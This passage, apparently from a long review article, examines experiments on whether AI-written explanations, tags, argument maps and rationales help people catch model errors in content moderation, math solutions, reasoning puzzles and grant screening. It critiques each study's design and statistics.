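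The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points overall and by 7.2 points on posts with subtle prejudice. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by only 2.4 points on those posts, and some of them lowered it. When the model described one prejudiced post as harmless, 39.8 per cent of participants judged it correctly, compared with 55.4 per cent of those who had no explanation.

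Both kinds of prose added four to five seconds to a median of 10.6 seconds per post. The name of the group, only a word or two, also added about four seconds. Zhang and colleagues infer that moderators spent the extra time thinking, not reading. If so, shortening an explanation won't necessarily make it faster to use.

### Tags from a model, for people without the training

The closest later study, *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025), tested model-made tags with 100 less experienced reviewers, recruited through the crowdwork site Clickworker. GPT-4o tagged a set of training texts, and smaller models learned from these to tag new ones. "Intent" tags marked words that expressed, for example, a threat or a demeaning comparison, and "group" tags marked mentions of social groups. For comparison, some participants saw random highlights, or a random number in place of the software's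 confidence that a text was hateful.

| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 67% | 27.04 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.33 |
| Random highlights in place of intent tags | 66% | 38.28 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.12 |
| Random highlights in place of group tags | 64% | 39.52 |
| Software's confidence | 71% | 31.78 |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.67 |

Intent tags raised accuracy by 12 points but made decisions 23 per cent slower, the opposite of the pattern at Snapchat. Random highlights slowed decisions even more and didn't improve accuracy, which is evidence that the benefit came from what the tags marked and not from the highlighting itself. Group tags hardly helped, and naming the group alone didn't improve accuracy in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues either, so reviewers apparently need to know what the post does to the group.

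Expertise could explain why tags saved time in one study but slowed people down in the other. A professional who knows the policy can use a tag to find the decisive words, while a newcomer has to work out why those words matter. But the studies also used different posts, tags and instructions, and neither compared experts with newcomers on the same task. The gain of 12 points may be inflated, because five senior moderators had screened the tagged texts and kept only those on which at least four of them agreed.

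No one has yet tested whether model-made tags would save professionals time, though the tags have improved. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on PLEAD and reached a production F1 of 69.93 per cent. On artificial posts that combined targets and insults in new ways, the score fell to 22.95 per cent. Replacing three quarters of the training posts with artificial ones raised the score on these posts to 44.98 per cent. Larger and newer models may well do better, but the weakness matters because the Snapchat moderators said that slang, unknown words and missing cultural context made them unsure in their regular work.

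For such posts, Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding a free-text explanation to the tags, which they expect to improve accuracy but not speed. Moderators would need to check the explanation too. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations that language models had written for hate-speech verdicts. They rated the content lower when the verdict was wrong, but still found the writing acceptably fluent.

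## Finding the wrong step: four displays of the same solution

Zhou and colleagues asked people to locate errors, whereas the Snapchat moderators were not asked to point out false tags. Their study appeared in March 2026 at IUI, a conference on user interfaces. Undergraduates at two US universities each checked ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They decided whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, entered the number of the step where it went wrong. They had no time limit, but they couldn't go back and change an answer. The researchers analysed the results of 125 students, after dropping four whose average times were suspiciously short or long.

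Each student saw all ten solutions in the same display, either plain text, stepwise text, pseudo-code or a graph. The problems came from GSM8K, a widely used set of word problems for schoolchildren, and the solutions were four to seven steps long.

### One error in four displays

The paper illustrates its displays with a bathroom that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long. The tiles are 6 inches across, and the question asks for the floor area in square feet. The correct answer is 50. The solution in the paper contains no mistake, so here is a version with an invented one in step 4, where the number of inches in a foot should be 12:

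1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. In feet, the width is 60 ÷ 12 = 5.
3. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
4. In feet, the length is 120 ÷ 10 = 12.
5. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

The plain display is an ordinary chain of thought. It shows the problem, then the steps as consecutive paragraphs, then the answer. A student who checks every line will reach the error, but the layout doesn't help her compare step 4 with step 2.

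Stepwise text also uses sentences, but it shows one step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back. A panel on the left holds the problem and a short summary of its figures, and each quantity keeps its own colour in both panels. The student can concentrate on step 4, but she has to remember that step 2 divided by 12 or click back to check.

Pseudo-code looks like a simple computer program, with a panel that tracks the value of each variable. The two conversions would look like this:

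```
width_feet  = width_inches / 12
length_feet = length_inches / 10
```

These lines ought to match, so the 10 stands out even to someone who isn't doing the arithmetic.

The graph shows quantities as boxes and operations as the links between them. One branch runs from 60 inches through "÷ 12" to 5 feet, another runs from 120 inches through "÷ 10" to 12 feet, and the two meet at 60 square feet. The mismatched divisors are as easy to see as in the code. The student can also see which quantities the error affects, because the width branch doesn't depend on the faulty step.

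This error is easier to spot in the code and the graph because the problem contains two parallel calculations. If the last step had read 5 × 10 = 55, the student would have had to do the same multiplication in every display to catch the mistake.

### One tagged solution behind every display

Zhou and colleagues first had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, produce a single tagged version of each solution, because four separately written explanations would differ in wording and detail, which could affect the scores. The tags label the facts in the problem, the steps, formulas, calculations, variables and final answer, and a further tag identifies the faulty step. A model then combined these tags with a fixed template for each display, turning the 500 solutions in the pool into 2,000 web pages before the experiment began.

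This procedure should give every display the same steps and the same error, but a model that writes web pages can still leave something out. The stepwise version of the bathroom problem on Zhou and colleagues' project website never calculates the length, although the code and graph versions do. That sample may have been shortened for the website, but a similar omission in the experiment would have put one display at a disadvantage.

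### Nine kinds of planted error

The wrong solutions came from a dataset that Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) built to test how well language models find mistakes. GPT-4 took a correct solution, picked a step at random and altered it according to a rule for one of nine kinds of error. Later steps carried the wrong result forward. The examples below are invented, except the one on counting. That one comes from the dataset's instructions, because the bathroom problem has no days to count.

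| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The sum is right but its result is wrong | 5 × 10 = 55 |
| Counting | The solution miscounts days | Sunday, Tuesday and Thursday count as two days |
| Context value | The solution misquotes a number from the problem | 30 tiles long instead of 20 |
| Contradictory step | The solution misquotes its own earlier result | The width is 5 feet, but the last step uses 6 |
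| Missing step | The solution skips a necessary step | 5 feet × 120 inches = 600 |
| Hallucination | The solution invents a fact | A cupboard takes up 8 square feet |
| Unit conversion | The solution converts units wrongly | 120 inches ÷ 10 = 12 feet |
| Operator | The solution uses the wrong operation | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Formula confusion | The solution uses the wrong formula | The perimeter, 2 × (5 + 10) = 30 |

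In a check of 180 altered solutions, 92.5 per cent followed the rules.

When researchers plant errors, they know where each one is, can put the same one in every display, and don't have to wait for a model to make enough errors of a rare kind.

The method also makes parts of the task too easy. Li and colleagues put one error in each solution and discarded any case in which the final answer was still right. A student could therefore reject an answer of 60 square feet by calculating the bathroom's area as 50, without using the explanation. No model made these mistakes unprompted, and when a model does misunderstand a question, the misunderstanding may run through every step, leaving no single wrong step to find.

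Zhou and colleagues also compared the displays on each of the nine kinds of error. They found no significant differences, although the new displays tended to score higher than plain text on most kinds. They conclude that the benefit doesn't depend on the kind of error, but they have too little data to support this. Each student saw one error of each kind, which gives only about 31 answers per display for each kind. If about 80 per cent of answers are right, the margin of error on the difference between two displays is roughly 20 percentage points. The graph could be very good at exposing missing steps but no help with calculation errors, and this experiment would probably not have detected that.

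### Better scores, similar times

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students who saw the graph judged about 8.6 out of ten solutions correctly, compared with about 7.4 for those who saw plain text. After correction for multiple comparisons, all three new displays did statistically significantly better than plain text, with the strongest evidence for the graph (p = 0.003) and the weakest for stepwise text (p = 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). The results for locating the faulty step follow the same pattern. The three new displays did not differ significantly from each other in judging accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that a graph is better than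 code or stepwise text.

The study also doesn't establish that any display is faster. No display differed significantly from plain text in time, although the abstract lists shorter times among the findings. A seven-second difference is small compared with the standard deviation of students' times, which was 36 to 41 seconds. The paper also prints the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for judging, locating and time. This is probably a copying error, since three different measurements are very unlikely to give identical results. The separate comparisons with plain text have their own figures and are a better guide.

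The second column, for locating errors, matters most to a reviewer who wants to correct an explanation. Plain text scores lowest there, 7.4 points below its own score for judging solutions. With the graph, the two scores are almost equal. Students reading plain text may more often have noticed that an answer was wrong without finding out why, perhaps because they had solved the problem themselves.

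### Colour, summaries and buttons

Besides structure, the plain display lacked four things that all three new displays had in some form: coloured quantities, a summary of the problem, a second panel and step controls. A student with the graph might have done better simply because the summary reminded her that the bathroom was 20 tiles long.

Comparing the graph with stepwise text is fairer, because both have these extras and differ mainly in whether they use a diagram or sentences. Stepwise text scored 7.1 points higher than plain text for judging solutions, and the graph added another 5.0. For locating the faulty step, the gains were 13.2 and 5.9 points. Most of the improvement therefore came with the change from plain to stepwise text, and the rest may be due to the graph or to chance.

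Zhou and colleagues asked students to rate each of the extra features. Among students with the graph, 85 per cent rated the colours neutral or positive, and 97 per cent said the same of seeing one step at a time. Only 57 per cent of students with pseudo-code rated seeing one step at a time neutral or positive. These figures overstate approval because they include neutral answers, and they don't show whether the features helped students find more errors.

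A little evidence suggests that controlling the pace isn't the important part. *Seeing the Reasoning*, an experiment on checking factual claims, varied how a model's rationale appeared, for example after a delay or only on request. The variations had no significant effect on people's trust or on whether they took the model's advice, but the correctness of the rationale did. This evidence is limited because revealing a whole rationale later differs from letting people step through it.

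A better test of structure would give every group the same colours, summary and controls, and include a version of the prose that stays on one page. The Graphionale experiment comes closer by keeping the layout nearly constant.

### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

The pool held 450 wrong solutions and 50 correct ones, and each student saw nine wrong and one correct. As in the Snapchat experiment, someone who judged every solution wrong would have scored 90 per cent, which is higher than the average score for any of the four displays.

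With this mix, suspicion pays. Suppose a careful reader catches 80 per cent of wrong solutions and accepts 95 per cent of correct ones. A suspicious reader catches 90 per cent of wrong solutions but accepts only half of the correct ones. Their accuracy depends on how many of the solutions are wrong:

| Reader | Nine in ten are wrong | One in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 95% = 81.5% | 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 95% = 93.5% |
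| Suspicious | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% | 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54% |

Suspicious readers do well in the experiment, so a display could have raised the scores merely by making people more suspicious. That suspicion would be a serious problem in an office where the model is usually right.

The results do rule out the simplest version of this worry, that students with the graph rejected every solution without reading it. They also had to name the faulty step, and they did so correctly in 85.2 per cent of cases. A random guess among four to seven steps is right at most a quarter of the time.

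The average scores also set limits on over-reliance. Students with plain text got 7.35 of the ten judgements right on average. If they all accepted the one correct solution, they caught 6.35 of the nine wrong ones, and if they all rejected it, they caught 7.35. Their over-reliance was therefore between 18 and 29 per cent. The same calculation gives 5 to 16 per cent for the graph. Since these ranges don't overlap, the students with the graph caught more errors on average, however they treated the correct solution. Under-reliance can't be measured well, because each display had only about 31 judgements of correct solutions.

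The mix probably also raised detection in all four displays by changing how people read. A student who has found mistakes in the first six solutions has much more reason to keep looking in the seventh than a reviewer who has approved thirty correct answers in a row. Li and colleagues cite an accuracy of 97 per cent for GPT-4 on GSM8K, and at that rate most batches of ten would contain no errors. The detection rates in this experiment are best read as measures of how well people find errors when they expect them.

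Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted every student to see all nine kinds of error, and adding nine correct solutions would have made the task long enough to tire them. But they could have shown each student five wrong solutions and five correct ones and rotated the kinds of error among students.

### From floor tiles to grant applications

The bathroom problem contains every fact needed to solve it, and readers can check each step using arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues argue that their designs could also work for other tasks where people check a model's reasoning, such as spreadsheet analysis and medical diagnosis. Extending them to spreadsheets seems reasonable, but diagnosis is a bigger jump because a doctor may have to judge whether a symptom is strong evidence, and two competent doctors may disagree.

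*When the Chain Breaks* tested its diagrams of model reasoning on mathematics, logic and information retrieval. It warns that nobody has validated them for tasks such as legal argument, where it is often unclear what counts as an error and marking a step in red may be too blunt.

The theatre's application contains both kinds of step. With a graph, a reviewer would see the wrong budget figure behind the 45 per cent, but she would still have to judge for herself whether the late report deserved two minus signs or one.

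## Argument maps against organised text: the Graphionale experiment

In the arithmetic experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the graph came with colours and a summary that the plain text lacked, so the graph itself may not explain the better scores. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by generating a diagram and a text from the same statements. Their system, Graphionale, draws argument graphs, which they call argument maps. The study is due to appear in November 2026 at UIST, a conference on user interfaces.

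### What ten users asked for

The researchers began by asking ten people at their own institution, most of them research scientists, what such a map should look like. All ten used language models daily. Each worked through two common-sense questions, read an explanation as text, looked at the same explanation as a rough diagram, and sketched improvements.

Participants wanted short text in the boxes, because full sentences in a diagram felt like reading the text again. They wanted the map to follow the order in which they would decide, first ruling out the obviously wrong options and then comparing the rest. They couldn't tell what the lines between boxes meant, so they asked for colours or symbols to separate support from objection. They also wanted a limit on the map's size, and one suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes in each.

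These preferences come from ten people who already knew the technology well. The main experiment gives some reason to doubt that people can tell which format works best for them.

### One argument in two formats

Graphionale builds a map in two steps. First, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 receives a question and an answer and breaks the case for that answer into single claims. It labels each claim as a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the final conclusion, and connects the claims with links marked "support" or "objection". Because the model starts from the answer, the map shows a case for that answer, not how a model found it.

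Here is an invented puzzle, simpler than the real ones. The mango costs more than the kiwi, the pear costs less than the kiwi, and the plum is the cheapest of the four. Which fruit is the second most expensive? The right answer is the kiwi, but suppose the model has to argue for the pear:

| Box | Link |
|---|---|
| mango – costs more than – kiwi | supports "pear: second" |
| pear – costs less than – kiwi | supports "pear: second" |
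| plum – is – cheapest | opposes "plum: second" |
| plum: second | opposes "answer: pear" |
| pear: second | supports "answer: pear" |

The two "opposes" links in a row count in favour of the pear, since ruling out a rival helps the chosen answer. Newcomers to these maps have to learn to read the links this way.

In the second step, the model shortens each claim either to a subject, a relation and an object of a few words each, as in the table, or to a label of up to six words. The reader can hover over a box to see the full sentence and fold or unfold branches. Support and objection have different colours and line styles.

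For the text version, the model turns the same map into headings and bullet points:

> **The pear is the second most expensive**
> - The mango costs more than the kiwi.
> - The pear costs less than the kiwi.
> - However, the plum can't be second, because it is the cheapest.

Both versions contain the same flaw. The facts are true, but they put two fruits above the pear, so it can't be second. But the versions differ in more than shape, because the text shows every sentence while the map hides the sentences until the reader hovers.

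### Fifteen puzzles, five wrong rationales

Wang and colleagues recruited 223 US adults through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They randomly assigned each person to the map or the text, and to verbal or visual puzzles. The results cover the 204 people who passed the attention checks, in four groups of 46 to 57.

The verbal puzzles came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tests for language models. In the easy puzzles, participants worked out when someone had a gap in their day. In the hard ones, they put seven objects in order or tracked seven objects through a series of swaps. The visual puzzles came from I-RAVEN, which is modelled on a well-known type of intelligence test. Each puzzle is a grid of pictures with one missing, and the solver has to work out the rules for features such as size, number and shade to pick the picture that fits.

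Each person solved 5 easy puzzles and 10 hard ones. For each puzzle, they gave an answer, read the rationale, and then gave a final answer. Ten of the rationales reached the right answer and five reached a wrong one, four of them on hard puzzles. The screen showed no separate recommendation, because earlier research suggests that people think harder without one, but the last box of the map stated the model's answer.

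A participant who accepted every answer would have scored 67 per cent, a higher score than the same approach would have earned in the arithmetic experiment, where nine solutions in ten were wrong. The bonus required more than 70 per cent, so participants still had a reason to look for at least one error.

### Better on words, worse on pictures

The table shows how scores changed when people had the map instead of the text. The figures marked "about" follow from the regression coefficients in the paper, and none of them is statistically significant.

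| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | −14.4 points | about +11 points |
| Error correction | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Under-reliance | about +3 points | +18.6 points |
| Appropriate trust | about +3 points | −16.5 points |

On verbal puzzles, people with a map accepted an average of 0.7 fewer of the five wrong answers and corrected 0.6 more. On visual puzzles, they corrected an average of 1.2 fewer wrong answers and rejected almost two more of the ten right ones.

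The evidence for harm on visual puzzles is much stronger (p < 0.001) than the evidence for benefit on verbal ones (p = 0.033 for over-reliance and 0.040 for error correction). The strongest result is the reversal of the effect between the two puzzle types, which was significant on all four measures.

On hard verbal puzzles alone, the map cut over-reliance by 19.9 points and raised error correction by 18.2 points, both with p = 0.002. Wang and colleagues found no significant benefit on easy puzzles and infer that the map helps only when the reasoning is demanding. They may be right, but each participant saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong rationale, which gives about 50 answers per format and a margin of error of nearly 20 points on the difference. If the combined reduction of 14.4 points weights easy and hard puzzles equally, as such estimates usually do, over-reliance on the easy puzzle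 fell by about 9 points. The results therefore support a gain on hard puzzles reasonably well but don't rule out a gain on easy ones.

The net benefit on verbal puzzles was also small. Appropriate trust rose by about 3 points, or half a puzzle in fifteen, because most rationales were right and the map didn't help people accept those. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the lower over-reliance would prevent between one and two bad judgements in a hundred, while 3 points of extra under-reliance would add two or three. The increase in under-reliance could easily be zero, but a fund whose model is usually right shouldn't expect a map to improve its decisions much. It might still want the map if paying out on a wrong answer costs far more than rechecking a right one.

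### People liked the format that served them worse

Afterwards, participants rated their experience on seven-point scales. On verbal puzzles, people with the map gave lower ratings than people with the text for satisfaction (by 0.76), usability (0.72) and how much they had learned (0.82), and reported more mental effort (0.53). On visual puzzles, where the map made decisions worse, people with the map gave higher ratings for satisfaction (0.74), engagement (0.99) and helpfulness (0.68). They also reported more mental effort (0.94), but spent 28.2 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 36.7 for people with the text.

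No participant in the main experiment saw both formats, so the results show differences between groups, not which format people would choose when offered both. Still, a company that used a satisfaction survey to choose a format would pick the worse one for both kinds of puzzle.

Low ratings on the verbal puzzles may partly reflect the model's mistakes. Among people with the verbal map, 22.8 per cent tied their confidence in the design to whether the model's reasoning was accurate, compared with 5.9 per cent for the visual map. One of them stopped trusting the model after catching it in an error. People using a format that exposes errors will notice more of them and may well blame the format.

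*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found a similar gap in an earlier experiment. It tested designs that push people to think before they accept an AI's advice on decisions about the nutritional content of food. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Other studies give weaker support. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants from one university six formats of reasoning by GPT-5. Three of them are the most informative:

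| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct reasoning | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

The most popular format did badly, but it led by only two votes. Each person looked for errors once in each format, so each false-alarm rate is based on about 25 answers, and the gap between 7.7 and 19.2 per cent is about three answers. The gap in locating errors is harder to dismiss, but the smaller-problems format did almost as well as the plain chain, so structure itself can't be the cause. The formats also came from different prompts and differed in wording and detail. Participants rated the plain chain the easiest to understand and the one they would rely on most, so on some questions their opinions agreed with their performance.

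People's preference for a type of explanation does not reliably predict whether they will perform better or worse with it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 7 of the 11 people who preferred feature-based explanations did better with example-based ones, but chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided in the same direction more than a quarter of the time. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants liked explanations in ordinary language best, and these led to better performance than maps of important features. But decision trees, which they liked least, led to the fewest repeated mistakes.

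### Readers who enjoy thinking

Wang and colleagues also measured need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. Participants rated four statements, including "Thinking is not my idea of fun."

On verbal puzzles, the map cut over-reliance by 19.5 points among the half of participants who scored higher on this trait. Their error correction rose by 15.2 points, which just missed significance (p = 0.052). The other half showed no reliable difference between map and text. This pattern makes sense if a map only lays out the argument and the reader still has to judge each link.

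The map may simply have made people with a high need for cognition more suspicious of all answers, including correct ones. Across the whole experiment, people with a higher need for cognition showed a larger drop in over-reliance when they had the map, but also a larger rise in under-reliance. The trait made no significant difference to the map's effect on appropriate trust or error correction.

Buçinca and colleagues likewise found that their designs mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, who also liked those designs less. They worry that such designs widen the gap between people who already do well and everyone else. But on the simpler part of their task, finding the source of carbohydrates in a meal, both groups improved by a similar amount when the AI was wrong. The success rate rose from 8 to 29 per cent among people with a high need for cognition and from 9 to 26 per cent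 among the others.

### Does the diagram have to match the problem?

Wang and colleagues draw on a classic theory of diagrams to explain the reversal. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) compares a text and a diagram that hold the same information. The text stores it in sequence, while the diagram stores it by location, so related items can sit together and a reader can see at a glance what they would otherwise have to work out. But what a diagram makes easy to see may not be what the reader needs.

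On this theory, the map suits Graphionale's verbal puzzles because they consist of facts and inferences, and the map has a box for each fact and a line for each inference. It suits the visual puzzles less well because it translates their pictures into boxes of words, which the reader has to decode while keeping the grid in mind. Many participants with the visual puzzles asked for highlights on the pictures themselves, and the map did harm on easy visual puzzles as well as hard ones. Both findings fit this account.

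The text also translates the pictures into words, and more than a quarter of the people who read text with visual puzzles asked for highlights too. The mismatch between words and pictures explains why a map wouldn't help with visual puzzles, but not why it would be so much worse than bullet points with the same content.

Compression could account for the rest. A box about a visual puzzle might contain only "color progression: 31 → 59 → 87", where the numbers are shades of grey. The text states such a rule in a sentence, but the map shows that sentence only when the reader hovers over the box. The shorter times on visual puzzles are consistent with people skimming the labels, although Wang and colleagues attribute them to a false sense of understanding that replaced checking.

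Their account only partly fits the data. The clearest effects were that people rejected more right answers and corrected fewer wrong ones, whereas a map that made bad reasoning look authoritative should mainly have increased over-reliance. The same effects would also appear if people gave up on the map and kept their own first answer. The four measures use only final answers, but every participant also answered before reading the rationale, so comparing the two answers could show who changed their mind and in which direction.

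The rationales for the two kinds of puzzle also tended to contain different kinds of error. Before the experiment, two researchers checked 60 rationales for wrong answers. Half drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, mostly in verbal puzzles, and 43 per cent contained false statements, especially in visual ones. The experiment used wrong rationales that reflected this pattern. A map shows the links between statements, so it should expose a bad inference, but it displays false statements in the same way as true ones. The benefit on verbal puzzles might therefore depend on the type of error rather than the type of puzzle. This could explain part of the difference in error correction, but not why people with visual maps rejected so many right answers. Testing it would require verbal puzzles whose rationales contain false statements and visual puzzles whose rationales contain bad inferences.

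### Tidy text and puzzles with one answer

The text in this experiment was already organised, with the conclusion as a heading and the reasons as bullets underneath, so the results don't show how a map compares with a long unbroken paragraph. A map might beat such a paragraph by more than 14 points, since readers would have to do some of the organising themselves.

Research on learning also suggests that organised text is a serious alternative to argument maps. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping*, found that students recalled more of an argument immediately after reading a map than after reading ordinary text. But in *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, students who built outlines and students who built maps both did well on immediate recall. Robinson and Kiewra (1995), in *Visual Argument*, ran two experiments with 153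 students and found diagrams better than outlines for learning how ideas relate, provided that students had enough time. All three studies measured learning, and a reader can remember an argument without noticing that it is wrong.

The participants were members of the public with no professional stake in the answers. Moderators at Snapchat worked faster with tags, while less experienced reviewers in a later study worked more slowly. A grants officer might therefore respond to a map differently from someone on Prolific. Practice could also matter, because the participants had only a tutorial and fifteen puzzles to learn an unfamiliar notation.

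Every puzzle also had one provable answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions often involve ambiguity and conflicts between values that don't break down into steps. For the theatre's application, a map could show that the case for refusal depends on staff pay being over the limit, but it couldn't determine how much a late report should count. It also might not expose the false 45 per cent, which would appear as an ordinary box with a valid link to the refusal.

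## Rationales that argue for a verdict, and formats that show both sides or none

Graphionale's maps and texts each gave reasons for only one answer. Most written rationales do the same, because developers ask a model for a verdict and its reasons, and the model gives reasons that fit the verdict. A rationale for refusing the theatre's grant might cover the budget and the late report in two paragraphs and never mention the 120 young people, leaving the reviewer with only the case for refusal.

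### 228 screeners and 48 health projects

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in the 2024 health equity competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social enterprises. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 entries, deciding whether each one met the minimum standard for the next round. Of these screeners, 72 counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 were community screeners, though press reports call all 228 experienced.

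GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, recommended whether to pass or fail each entry. Screeners saw no recommendation, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale. Each screener worked under two of these three conditions, on randomly chosen entries. The screeners made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each.

They used a standard checklist with both objective criteria, which concern facts, and subjective ones, which call for opinion. In the theatre's case, an objective criterion would be whether staff pay is over the limit, and a subjective one would be whether the town needs another youth theatre.

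With either kind of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When the model recommended a pass, or a fail on objective grounds, the rationale made no significant difference. But when the model recommended a fail on subjective grounds, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if they had read a rationale. Experts and non-experts showed the same pattern.

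The rationale was most persuasive on subjective criteria, where screeners had the least to check it against. A screener can look up whether an entry meets a factual requirement, but if the model writes that an entry lacks originality, she can only compare that claim with her own opinion.

Lane and colleagues also tracked the screeners' mouse movements. Those who clicked more while considering an objective reason to fail an entry were more likely to overrule the model, especially if they were shown a rationale. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability, since a sceptical reader can look up a factual claim. But the disagreement may have come first, because someone who already disagrees with a recommendation has more reason to click around.

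### Agreement and errors

A conference paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners with AI were "19% more likely" to agree with the model. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of a later version by the technology firm Okoone, reports that screeners agreed with the model about 75 per cent of the time in both AI conditions. Screeners without AI made decisions that matched the model's unseen recommendations in 54 per cent of cases. The 19 per cent probably means percentage points, because a relative increase of 19 per cent would raise the 54 per cent rate only to about 64 per cent.

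Okoone also writes that evaluators accepted the model's recommendations 67 per cent of the time overall. This looks like an average over all three conditions, including the one where nobody saw a recommendation, so it probably isn't an acceptance rate.

Overall agreement was about the same with and without a rationale, which is consistent with the 12-point effect on subjective criteria. If one recommendation in five was a fail on subjective grounds, a 12-point rise there would move the overall rate by only 2.4 points, too little to notice in a figure like "about 75". A fund that monitored only its staff's overall agreement with the model could easily miss the effect.

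Decisions were judged against the verdicts of four human experts, which were treated as correct. According to the 2025 conference paper, both AI conditions led to better decisions than screening without AI, and adding a rationale did not improve them further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. In both accounts, decisions were no better with a rationale than with a bare recommendation, but the accounts differ on whether screeners given a rationale still did better than those with no AI.

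The later version also shows more clearly which mistakes screeners made. With rationales, they advanced fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but they rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced. The researchers connect this with negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejecting an entry also commits nobody to spending money, and a fluent rationale makes the rejection easy to justify.

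Wrong rejections are harder for a funder to notice than wrong approvals. If the arts fund backs a weak theatre, the weakness shows within a year, but if it turns down a good one, the theatre may close, and nothing in the fund's records will indicate that the refusal was a mistake.

The researchers call a reviewer's correct rejection of bad advice a "productive override". With only two possible verdicts, this is the same as error correction. Wright quotes their conclusion that rationales suppress such overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". In the conference paper, screeners agreed more when a rationale was persuasive and when its judgements on different criteria were consistent. Consistency is poor evidence of truth here because one model wrote all the judgements, and a mistaken view of an entry could affect them all.

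The findings about errors are uncertain because the 3,002 decisions concern only 48 entries. The wrong rejections may come from a few projects that GPT-4 misjudged, and a different 48 entries could give different results. The answers counted as correct are also four people's opinions about early-stage ideas. The 2025 paper raises the concern that rationales lead screeners to reject unconventional projects with high potential, but those are the projects a panel of four is most likely to misjudge.

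### More agreement without better judgement

Marusich and colleagues tested rationales on questions with known answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 320 people recruited online read a table of facts about a person. Half predicted whether a student had passed a course, and half used American census data to predict whether an adult earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o supplied its own prediction, which was right about 70 per cent of the time.

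One group saw only this prediction. The others also read a rationale in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. To keep almost everything else constant, the researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three instructions, with rationales of similar length. The text appeared word by word, which discouraged people from skipping it. Participants learned the right answer after each of 20 decisions.

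The researchers had preregistered their expectation that more persuasive rationales would make people follow the model more and decide less accurately. Accuracy didn't change significantly (p = 0.44), but reliance on the model differed between the groups (p = 0.03). People with rationales followed both its right and its wrong predictions more often.

Simple arithmetic explains how compliance can rise while accuracy barely moves. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person follows a share *r* of its right predictions and *w* of its wrong ones, then

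*accuracy* = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

Suppose the model is right 70 per cent of the time, and a person follows 80 per cent of its right predictions and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68 per cent. A rationale that raises both rates by five points increases her accuracy to 70 per cent. With 80 people per style making 20 decisions each, the margin of error on that difference is about three points, so the experiment could easily have missed it.

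The gain would grow with the model's accuracy. If the model were right 97 per cent of the time, those five points of extra compliance would add 4.7 points of accuracy, even though the person would catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

In exploratory analyses, which Marusich and colleagues hadn't registered in advance, the more persuasive rationales also seemed to slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Timing started only once the whole rationale was on screen, so the delay isn't just the time the text took to appear. Some of the extremely persuasive rationales contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which a company would be unlikely to use on its own staff. The increase in compliance was small, but it deserves more attention than these results. It appeared even though participants got feedback after every decision, whereas a grants officer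 may wait years to find out whether the model was right, or never find out.

If a rationale mainly increases compliance, a system could instead show the model's confidence as a number. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a blog article, describes a study in which Ruth Cohen and three colleagues compared the two. People caught 16.2 per cent of the model's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation, and 37.5 per cent when they saw only its estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. The researchers first titled the study "The Persuasion Paradox", then posted a revision with a more cautious title in August 2026. In the revision, the difference among the four kinds of support is just short of statistical significance (p = .055). They conclude in the abstract that "no single support strategy is universally effective."

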